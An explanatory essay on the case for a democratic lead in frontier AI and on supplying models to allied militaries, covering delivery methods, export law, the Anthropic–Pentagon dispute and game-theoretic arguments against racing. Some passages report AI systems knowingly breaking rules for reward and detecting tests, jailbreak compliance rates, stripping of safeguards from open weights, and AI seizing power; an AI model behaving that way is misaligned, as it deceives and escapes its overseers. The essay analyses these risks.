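# Whether democracies should lead in frontier AI, and what that means for supplying AI to foreign militaries

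## The two questions and the terms they need

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many developers and governments hold that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, in building these models. They also raise this claim when discussing who should supply AI to armed forces. For example, the defence ministry of a US ally might ask an American developer for its best model. Such requests do occur. In November 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it gives NATO's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models.

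The developer now faces two questions: whether democracies should be ahead in AI, and whether this ministry should have this model. People confuse them because "democracies must lead" sounds like an answer to both. A democratic lead is a gap in capability between developers based in democracies and those based in authoritarian states, usually measured in months. The ministry wants to use a model that already exists, and supplying it does not in itself change that gap. It might do so indirectly, by bringing in money for the next model or by giving a rival's spies another place to steal from. Someone could therefore badly want democracies to lead and still refuse the ministry, or think the whole race is a mistake and still help an ally defend its networks.

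Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026) that democracies should lead because the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape its rules, and that responsibility should rest with elected governments. Opponents answer that racing for a lead pushes companies and governments to skimp on safety and makes conflict with the rival more likely. As for the ministry's request, some would supply allies because allied forces face adversaries who also use AI. Others would restrict exports because nobody can reliably control a capability once it has left the country. A third group would supply the model on conditions, such as a ban on certain uses and a way to check that the customer complies.

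Much of the disagreement depends on what the customer receives. Building a frontier model takes compute (computing power), which in practice means a very large number of advanced chips. During training, those chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until its answers are good. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture together are the entire working model. Anyone with a copy can run it without the developer, but running it also takes compute, so the weights are of little use to a ministry without chips.

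Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell only the answers. Others can still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

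### Three ways of supplying a model

With hosted access, the model stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs. The ministry's staff send prompts over a network and get answers back. The supplier can monitor use as far as the contract allows, replace the model, add filters or close the account.

Military secrecy does not rule this out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes a cloud-only deployment in classified environments. The company runs its own "safety stack" there, a layer of checks around the model, and keeps the right to update the classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the department, and the company can end the contract if the department breaks its terms. OpenAI also argues that cloud-only delivery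 excludes fully autonomous weapons, since those would need the model on the device itself. That seems right for a drone that must act without a radio link, but it has little bearing on a model in a data centre that helps officers choose targets. This description of the deal is OpenAI's own, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of its main rival, Anthropic, reportedly dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

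Hosting carries a risk for the customer, because the supplier's government can also cut off access. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company cut off every customer to comply, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Installing the model on the customer's own classified network removes most of the supplier's control. The best evidence for this comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. The department warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no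 support for that claim. Anthropic has no role in deployment after it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. It cannot read the department's prompts, and it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The government version, Claude Gov, has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

Updates do not let the supplier regain access either. A new version of Claude is a new model that completely replaces the old one, and cloud providers and the department test it before they approve it for use. By the end of the case, the government had largely abandoned its claim about backdoor access. Anthropic keeps its influence over a model during training, before delivery, and the option of withholding the next one.

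Google offers allies a version of this arrangement. Google vice-president Sambi (2026) announced that customers can run the company's Gemini models in their own data centres. One option runs on hardware that Google supplies and is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. NATO's communications agency had already bought Google's air-gapped cloud for a training and analysis centre, according to Google Cloud (2025).

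The fullest transfer gives the ministry a copy of the weights on its own machines. In an installation, a cloud contractor or the supplier's equipment normally stands between the customer and the weights file, but here the customer holds the file directly. The supplier cannot monitor the model's use, change the model or switch it off. With enough chips, the ministry's engineers can retrain the model on military data or train out its refusals. They can also copy the file, as can a thief who gets into the network. The supplier's contract may forbid the customer to do any of this, but the supplier has no way of its own to detect a breach.

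A French agreement shows why a ministry might want to run AI on its own machines. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry awarded the French developer Mistral AI a framework agreement. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (The Star, 2026) reports that the models will run on French infrastructure and that Mistral will adapt them with defence data. The company promised "full control over critical data and technologies". But Mistral and the ministry answer to the same state, so France avoids the problem our allied ministry raises. Our allied ministry could use an open-weight model without asking anyone, since any army can download one.

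### Who can refuse

The developer can refuse to sell, or it can sell with use limits, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic kept those two limits. The District Court described them as purely contractual, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

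A developer's refusal is less firm than it looks when the customer is its own government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. The court later ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company, but left the department free to choose another vendor. A foreign ministry has no comparable power over an American firm, so it must look for another supplier if the developer refuses.

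The developer's government can refuse through export control, a rule that requires permission before a good, technology or service goes to a foreign country or person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a US Commerce Department regulation, defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". The definition also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. This is called a deemed export, and it is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If model weights are controlled technology, showing them to a British engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is an export to Britain.

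These rules apply unevenly to the three ways of supplying a model. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, handing over weights probably counts as a release of technology. Whether hosted access counts is much more doubtful, because the user never sees the weights or the code, and the bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government could reply that distillation turns access into a kind of transfer. The essay answers with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, yet the regulation excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export. I would not rely on that analogy for a ministry abroad, since the exclusion covers only releases inside the United States.

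Licensing officials also want to know who gets the item and what for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2000) defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, which excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries. The buyer may be someone else. In Google's deal, NATO's communications agency signed the contract, and the training and analysis centre will use the cloud. The end use is what the recipient does with the item. A licence application can only state what use is intended, and an export-control glossary from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock defines end use as a detailed description of how the recipient "intends to use" the goods. A supplier can check that description against actual use if it hosts the model, but has to rely on what the customer reports if it has handed over the weights.

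The customer's own law can also rule out a use. OpenAI's American contract, for example, permits "all lawful purposes" and then names the laws and policies that apply, including the Fourth Amendment and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes these standards as they stand today, so that a later change in the law would not loosen them. A German or South Korean ministry would be subject to different laws, and a developer that signed the same phrase with it would in effect let that country's parliament and courts set the limits. OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance covers "U.S. persons" and Anthropic's covers Americans, so both would need rewriting to protect an ally's own citizens.

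Allied law could turn out stricter than American law. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article in the Texas National Security Review, cites a survey in which 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, against 52 percent of Americans. The article suggests that either government might oppose an ally's use of such weapons on its territory. The polling is old and the policy claim is a guess, but they show that a customer can want stricter limits than the supplier.

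### What armed forces do with AI

Armed forces use AI far more often for mundane tasks than for killer robots, according to *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, although public argument about military AI tends to be about the robots. General-purpose models have widened the range of uses since that paper was published. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contracts, each worth up to $200 million, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and military intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting".

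Office work and logistics, such as drafting reports or ordering spare parts, cause little dispute beyond the worry about keeping secrets on someone else's servers. Cyber defence is a harder case, because finding a flaw in software is also the first step in attacking it. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. In the same paper, it warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure.

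Intelligence analysis can become part of targeting in a similar way. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses machine learning to speed up the analysis of drone video. Labelling vehicles in such video is analysis, but it becomes part of targeting when an officer uses the labels to decide what to strike. Weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision are at the far end of this range, and some other systems come close to them. For example, Anthropic says that the Chinese military has used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

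A supplier cannot easily sell a model for only the harmless uses in this range, because a model that drafts a ministry's letters can also summarise intercepted messages. Any limit on use has to come from the contract, filters or monitoring, and filters and monitoring depend heavily on how the supplier delivered the model.

The objections also differ by use. In emails to the department, which the District Court summarises, Amodei gave separate reasons for Anthropic's two limits. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause, an objection that better models could remove. On mass surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things "existing law was not written to address", and better models make that problem worse.

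## The case that democracies must lead in AI

Anthropic refuses two military uses of Claude but wants armed forces as customers. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic considers it important to supply the defence and intelligence services of the United States and its democratic allies because democracies need AI to resist autocracies.

Behind this is a longer argument that OpenAI, Google and the US government have also made in one form or another. Laid out as premises, it goes like this:

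1. Very powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. It will give whoever has it a large military and political advantage.
3. How people use it will depend on the kind of government that holds it.
4. Governments can keep democracies ahead, mainly by controlling who gets advanced chips.
5. A clear lead makes the arrival of such AI safer than a close race would.

Supporters conclude that democracies should gain and hold a lead. They also assume that nobody can get everyone to stop. Amodei argues that if every company in the democratic world halted development, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. Someone who thinks China would accept a verifiable halt could agree with all five premises and still prefer the halt.

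### What powerful AI would change

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on a task by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away, or considerably further. Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028.

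The evidence for this timing is mainly that models have improved predictably for more than a decade as developers trained them with more compute and data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended that trend in "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay of June 2024. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow another thousandfold to millionfold in four years. That could produce an AI able to do any remote job by about 2027. Millions of copies would then work on AI research and might fit a decade of progress into less than a year. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later reviewed the essay's forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

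The argument depends heavily on short timelines. Amodei estimates that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI will fall within those years. If powerful AI took fifteen years to build, China might be making its own frontier chips by then, and today's chip controls would have achieved little.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that assigns 10 million each to planning military strategy, making drones and researching weapons. He writes that an opponent three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Aschenbrenner compares the advantage to that of Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards. The summary of his essay attributes the conquest to superior technology and organisation,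 but leaves out smallpox and Cortés's many indigenous allies.

Anthropic makes the more practical argument that a government controlling a new model can deploy its capabilities within weeks, and that a lead in AI also speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws makes an advantage in cyber operations quite plausible. The much stronger claim that leading in AI would bring a decisive military advantage rests so far on analogies.

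Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would keep a country safe. Powerful AI might make it possible to track nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who run the arsenal, or hack the satellites that detect launches. Or a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment when a nuclear threat would make sense. He admits that none of this may be feasible and that deterrence may hold, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on it.

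Others hope to rely on counter-drones and better cyber defence. Amodei replies that those defences would need comparably powerful AI, so security would depend on a balance between the AI powers. He doubts the balance would last, because each generation of AI helps build the next, so the leader could pull away.

### The repression argument

A dictator needs police, informers, censors and soldiers to watch and arrest people, and this dependence limits him. They cost money, their numbers are limited, and some refuse when the orders become too cruel.

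Amodei describes how AI might remove that limit by doing the enforcers' work. Software could read all of a country's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Chatbots could use years of information about a citizen to steer that person towards loyalty. Armed drones could follow dissidents and would carry out any order. A ruler with these tools would need only a handful of people to cooperate, and a population without powerful AI of its own would have little chance of overthrowing him. Amodei therefore thinks this kind of rule might last indefinitely.

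Anthropic points to Xinjiang, the Chinese region where state security agencies combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to repress the population. It says China exports such technology to other autocrats. Xinjiang shows that AI can greatly extend what a police force can do. But the campaign there also relied on large numbers of officers and camp guards, so the argument's last step, that AI could replace the police, is still a forecast about better systems.

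The same reasoning applies to democracies, since an elected leader who wanted to stay in power could also use tools that need few people to operate. Amodei accepts this. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he worries about, just after the Chinese Communist Party, and notes that some of democracies' safeguards are already eroding. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* treats this as the central thesis of his essay. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, but would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy with strict oversight.

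A democratic lead could protect other countries from Chinese AI, but it would not obviously protect people in China. Their government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, and it could presumably automate more of that work with models a year or two behind the best. Amodei concedes a version of this point, that even if no power could conquer another, each could still repress its own people.

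In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested how a democratic lead in AI might help people living under autocracies. Democracies with better AI could offer information channels that autocracies lack the technical ability to block, and AI could advise dissidents on how to organise. He offered this only as a hope, and in the same essay he saw no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy. He worried that better propaganda and surveillance might favour its opponents.

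### Anthropic's plan for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is the fullest recent statement of how democracies could stay ahead. It describes a continuing contest on four fronts rather than a race with a finish line. The fronts are "intelligence" (which countries build the most capable models), "domestic adoption" (which ones make the best use of AI in their own companies and public services), "global distribution" (whose chips and models the world economy runs on), and "resilience" (which countries stay politically stable while AI upends their economies).

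Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front because better models also win customers. But it warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. It deliberately leaves resilience aside, an unfortunate omission because the fronts can conflict. Amodei has predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If a government speeds up adoption, as Anthropic recommends, it would presumably make that disruption happen sooner.

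The paper then describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the gap is growing. When an American laboratory releases a breakthrough model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set rules and secure their networks. The lead also attracts allies and scientists, which enlarges the market for American AI and extends the lead further.

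In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China puts its slightly weaker models to use more quickly in its economy and armed forces, so it never has to overtake the United States. Its hackers get further into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres offering cheap, good-enough models spread through poorer countries, and Beijing gains influence over those markets.

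The two versions differ mostly in chip policy. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data, but not the compute. They keep up by smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. Anthropic wants governments to close those routes, further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and promote American AI abroad. It expects an advantage in compute to compound, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use its models to help build their successors.

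Anthropic puts the current American lead at "at least several months", so its target would mean a much larger gap within two years. It shows no calculation behind the figure of 12 to 24 months and does not estimate how much each measure would add. Its two scenarios also bundle many outcomes together, so that tighter controls bring a growing lead, loyal allies, safer networks and a booming economy, and nearly everything goes wrong without them. Anthropic offers no scenario in which the controls tighten and China catches up anyway, or in which the United States leads and abuses its position. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of an almost religious unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. That is harsh, but the two scenarios do illustrate Anthropic's belief more than they test it.

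### How a lead might make AI safer

Supporters of a democratic lead argue that a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one. This is their reply to people who fear that developers will lose control of AI and so consider racing for a lead reckless. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will delay regulation for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner titled one section "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety", according to a course page at Aalborg University.

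Amodei describes the democracies' lead as a buffer. He argues that export controls would slow autocracies for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. He presents this as the only realistic way to slow AI development.

A lead improves safety only if developers use the extra time to take more care. American laboratories also compete with each other, so a two-year lead over DeepSeek would not relieve OpenAI of the pressure from Anthropic. Amodei recognizes this and wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies. In June 2026 he proposed mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block unsafe ones. The safety benefit therefore depends on both the lead and regulation. Using the lead this way is also hard to reconcile with the good scenario for 2028, in which the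 lead is still growing, because slowing down would normally shrink the gap unless export controls slowed China even more.

Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models used for comparison complied with 8 percent. Chinese laboratories also often release open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

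These are good reasons to prefer that a dangerous new ability appears first in an American laboratory. However, a lead delays the Chinese models without making them safer, and the delay helps if defenders use it to fix software or prepare for biological attacks. They could do far more in two years than in a few months, which is probably the best argument for the size of lead that Anthropic wants.

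Anthropic's most surprising claim here is that talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, which it supports, have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. The reasoning seems to be that a China well behind would have more to gain from an agreement, and Washington would have more to offer or withhold. Anthropic gives no example of a rival that became more willing to negotiate because it was losing, and Beijing could just as easily suspect that any safety agreement was a way of keeping it behind. Anthropic's better evidence is that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about AI risks themselves, but that gives them a reason to talk however large the gap is.

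### How the idea spread

Aschenbrenner was among the first to make the strongest version of this claim. According to Lawfare, he wrote in June 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake because the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. He feared that if China won, a stable totalitarian regime might rule the world. He also expected the US government to take over the leading laboratories.

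Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought a milder version to a wider public a month later in the Washington Post. He wrote that the future of AI would be either led by the United States and its allies or authoritarian, and that "there is no third option" (Ma 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). He called for a US-led coalition to improve security for AI developers, build far more data centres and power plants, set clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and establish international bodies to set norms. He warned that if authoritarians led in AI, they could force companies to hand over user data and could build new cyberweapons.

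In October 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy for the coalition. Democracies would secure their supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. They would gain military superiority as a stick and offer the benefits of AI as a carrot to every country that supported them. Eventually even their worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* that in such a race "the only winners will be machines". Think tanks also worried about falling behind. A Hoover Institution paper of November 2024 asked what would happen if enemies' AI caught "America and its friends" by surprise, and called the common belief in a large American lead too complacent.

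The claim then moved into corporate and government policy. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and the executives who announced its new AI principles wrote that democracies should lead in AI development. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", followed in July 2025 and aimed to secure American dominance and export American chips and models to allies. *The Adolescence of Technology* added the detailed argument about repression in January 2026, and *2028* quantified the lead four months later.

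### What supporters disagree about

People who say that democracies must lead often differ on, among other things, whether they want one country or a group of countries ahead. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States must win, and the Action Plan also puts America first. Altman wanted an American-led coalition. In *2028*, Anthropic refers to democracies throughout, but every frontier laboratory in its good scenario is American.

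Amodei's essay of June 2026 offers the most generous version. Members of his coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, defend each other against hostile AI and keep full authority over their own affairs. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and he would ideally like the whole world to join. He criticises the habit of treating AI as a matter of trade policy aimed at spreading American technology around the world. Under his proposal, allies would share in the lead instead of only buying from the leader.

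Supporters also differ on how long the lead has to last. The buffer argument requires a lead of a few years, enough time to build powerful AI carefully. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei said that even a temporary advantage would help, but he hoped democracies could make it durable. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. Aschenbrenner argues that a short lead at the right moment could be decisive, because rivals would be unable to catch up with whoever had the first superintelligence. Anthropic expects no such final victory and describes an advantage that democracies must keep defending.

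The biggest disagreement is over whether the lead is for bargaining with authoritarian states or dominating them. Anthropic describes it as a way for democracies to get "favorable terms" from those states. Amodei writes of a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, and his entente would leave its rivals facing "a superior foe". The two aims often appear in the same text, but they would look very different to the Chinese government. A government can more easily accept a rival that is a year ahead and wants a deal than one that plans to stay ahead permanently.

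A reader can reasonably accept the modest version of this case and reject the ambitious one, because the reasons for one do not automatically support the other. The worry about careless racing justifies a temporary lead that democracies use up by taking time for testing and security, but it gives no reason to seek permanent military superiority. The fear of automated repression points towards a much more ambitious goal, because China could sign a safety agreement and keep watching its own citizens.

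### The sellers' interest

Most of the people who make this argument also sell AI or invest in it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have contracts with the Pentagon. Tighter export controls would hold back their Chinese competitors, and a government campaign to promote American AI abroad would bring them customers. Altman proposed a large amount of new infrastructure of the kind his company needs. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis, and the fund later managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

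Anthropic says that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and it put its Pentagon business at risk over its two limits on military use. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also lists AI companies, including Anthropic, among the actors that might misuse powerful AI to gain power. Anthropic's willingness to lose business is good evidence that it believes its argument for democratic leadership in AI, though a sincere company can still be too optimistic about a policy that happens to hold back its competitors.

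## The case against racing for the lead

Many opponents of an AI race grant, at least for the sake of argument, that very powerful AI may come soon, that it could bring enormous military power, and that Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance. They still think racing is a mistake, even for the country that wins.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing narrowly, as AI policy driven by the wish to be first, in which a country avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most capable humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing expect AGI to give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to take control of everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider only whether racing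 serves the racing country's own interests. A moral case for racing would also have to show that this country's victory was much better for the world.

### The payoff matrices

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first set out the supporters' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

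| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is therefore A's "dominant" strategy, meaning it is better for A whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

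The paper then revises the payoffs in three steps. The table below shows one country's payoffs and its best reply to each of its rival's choices.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It alone holds back | Both race | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race | Race |
| Racing brings catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race | Race |
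| A decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Either | Race |
| Cooperation makes both safer | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hold back | Race |

Adding the catastrophic risks lowers the payoff of a joint race, but if its rival races, a self-interested country should still race too, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Pointing out the danger is therefore not enough to answer the race's supporters, who can agree and say that they have no choice.

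The paper next assumes a smaller payoff for racing while the rival holds back, because a rival slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Under this assumption, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is still weakly dominant, however, because it is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a prudent government would still race.

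Only the gains from cooperation change the advice. They turn the game into a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, in which each country does best by copying the other, so neither would want to change course alone whether both were holding back or both were racing. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back brings 5*p* on average and racing brings 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one third. Other payoffs would move the threshold, but in a stag hunt a country always needs some confidence that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back itself.

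One weakness of the exercise is that it counts the catastrophic risks only when both countries race. An AI that escaped control in one country would threaten the other too, and the authors admit that most of the risks exist even if only the rival is racing. The risks should therefore lower both countries' payoffs whenever either one races. That would make racing alone less tempting, which helps their argument, but it would also make holding back alone even worse.

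A footnote raises the possibility that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If a joint race scored below 0, holding back would be the best choice in the final version, whatever the rival did. A government that considered losing to China worse than extinction would rank the outcomes differently.

### How racing could end in catastrophe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. They describe five ways AI could cause one. An AI with goals of its own might seize power. A small group might use an obedient AGI to take over the world. A country that feared losing the race might start a war to stop the country in the lead. Many smaller disruptions might weaken institutions until they collapsed. Finally, people might keep handing decisions to AI until humans no longer controlled much, because those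 who refused would lose to competitors.

AI companies usually respond to worries about AI's dangers with research on alignment, which tries to make AI act as its designers intend. But even perfect alignment would only prevent an AI from seizing power against its makers' wishes. The other dangers call for treaties, laws and public debate, and a race leaves little of the time and openness these need.

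Racing also hurts technical safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A test that finds a model dangerous is useful only if the developer can stop, which is harder in a race. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need more capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI would slow their work as well. They have a point about technical research, but better models will not by themselves produce an agreement between the United States and China.

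*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the most recent version of the case, reduces the dangers to three: a rival might overtake the country that started the race, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of AI. The paper can cite evidence that earlier critics lacked. Investigations of security incidents in the summer of 2026 found AI systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward, and frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them. This evidence weakens the assumption that developers will notice a problem in time, though it does not show that a superintelligence would try to take over.

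Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count missiles, so two governments might each believe they were stronger and go to war. A race would also encourage both to automate military decisions, leaving less time to correct a mistake in a crisis.

### The Manhattan Trap

Amodei treats the chance that AI could find nuclear submarines as a reason for democracies to develop that capability first. Because of the same possibility, critics doubt that a nuclear-armed rival would do nothing while democracies developed it.

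Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop this in *The Manhattan Trap* into an argument against racing that starts from two of the racers' own assumptions. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at nearly every mental task, gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments are rational, know about this advantage and care above all about survival.

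On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence. Before it was finished, they might launch cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even a limited nuclear strike. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives them a reason to worry. In one set of simulation games that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

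The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, but each creates a problem:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no race to win.
- It might keep the project secret. But such a project would need so much electricity, so many chips and so many researchers that rivals would probably notice.
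- Its rivals might think they could win themselves. But then the race would be close, and nobody would have time to be careful.

Spies create a similar dilemma. If China can steal the model, the American lead disappears. If it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a preventive war would break out. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power to stop something that looked harmless. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A crisis might also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Preventive war thus seems most likely among governments that believe the strongest claims about AI, and those governments also have the most reason to race.

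Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to loss of control. An AI that could defeat every army would be a disaster if it escaped human control. For one country to gain such an advantage before others caught up, its AI would have to improve extremely fast, probably too fast for people to develop new methods of control. They argue only that loss of control is more likely, and would be worse, if AI gives as large a military advantage as supporters of racing expect, and they do not estimate how likely it is.

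Even an obedient superintelligence would concentrate power at home. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China, which would make a coup far easier. Amodei also fears misuse by democratic governments and AI companies, but Katzke and Futerman go further and conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy the race was supposed to defend.

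The trap argument applies only to people who hold both assumptions. It works well against Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to bring complete military dominance. It works less well against Anthropic's *2028*, which describes a continuing contest without a final winner. Someone who wants a lead of a year or two to repair vulnerable software doesn't need to believe in a decisive advantage.

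### Is China racing?

If the situation is a stag hunt, China's actions matter a great deal. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote him writing elsewhere that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

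In May 2026, one of his co-authors set out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and deal with demographic problems, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all technologies that many countries came to share. Beijing had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state-led AGI project would require.

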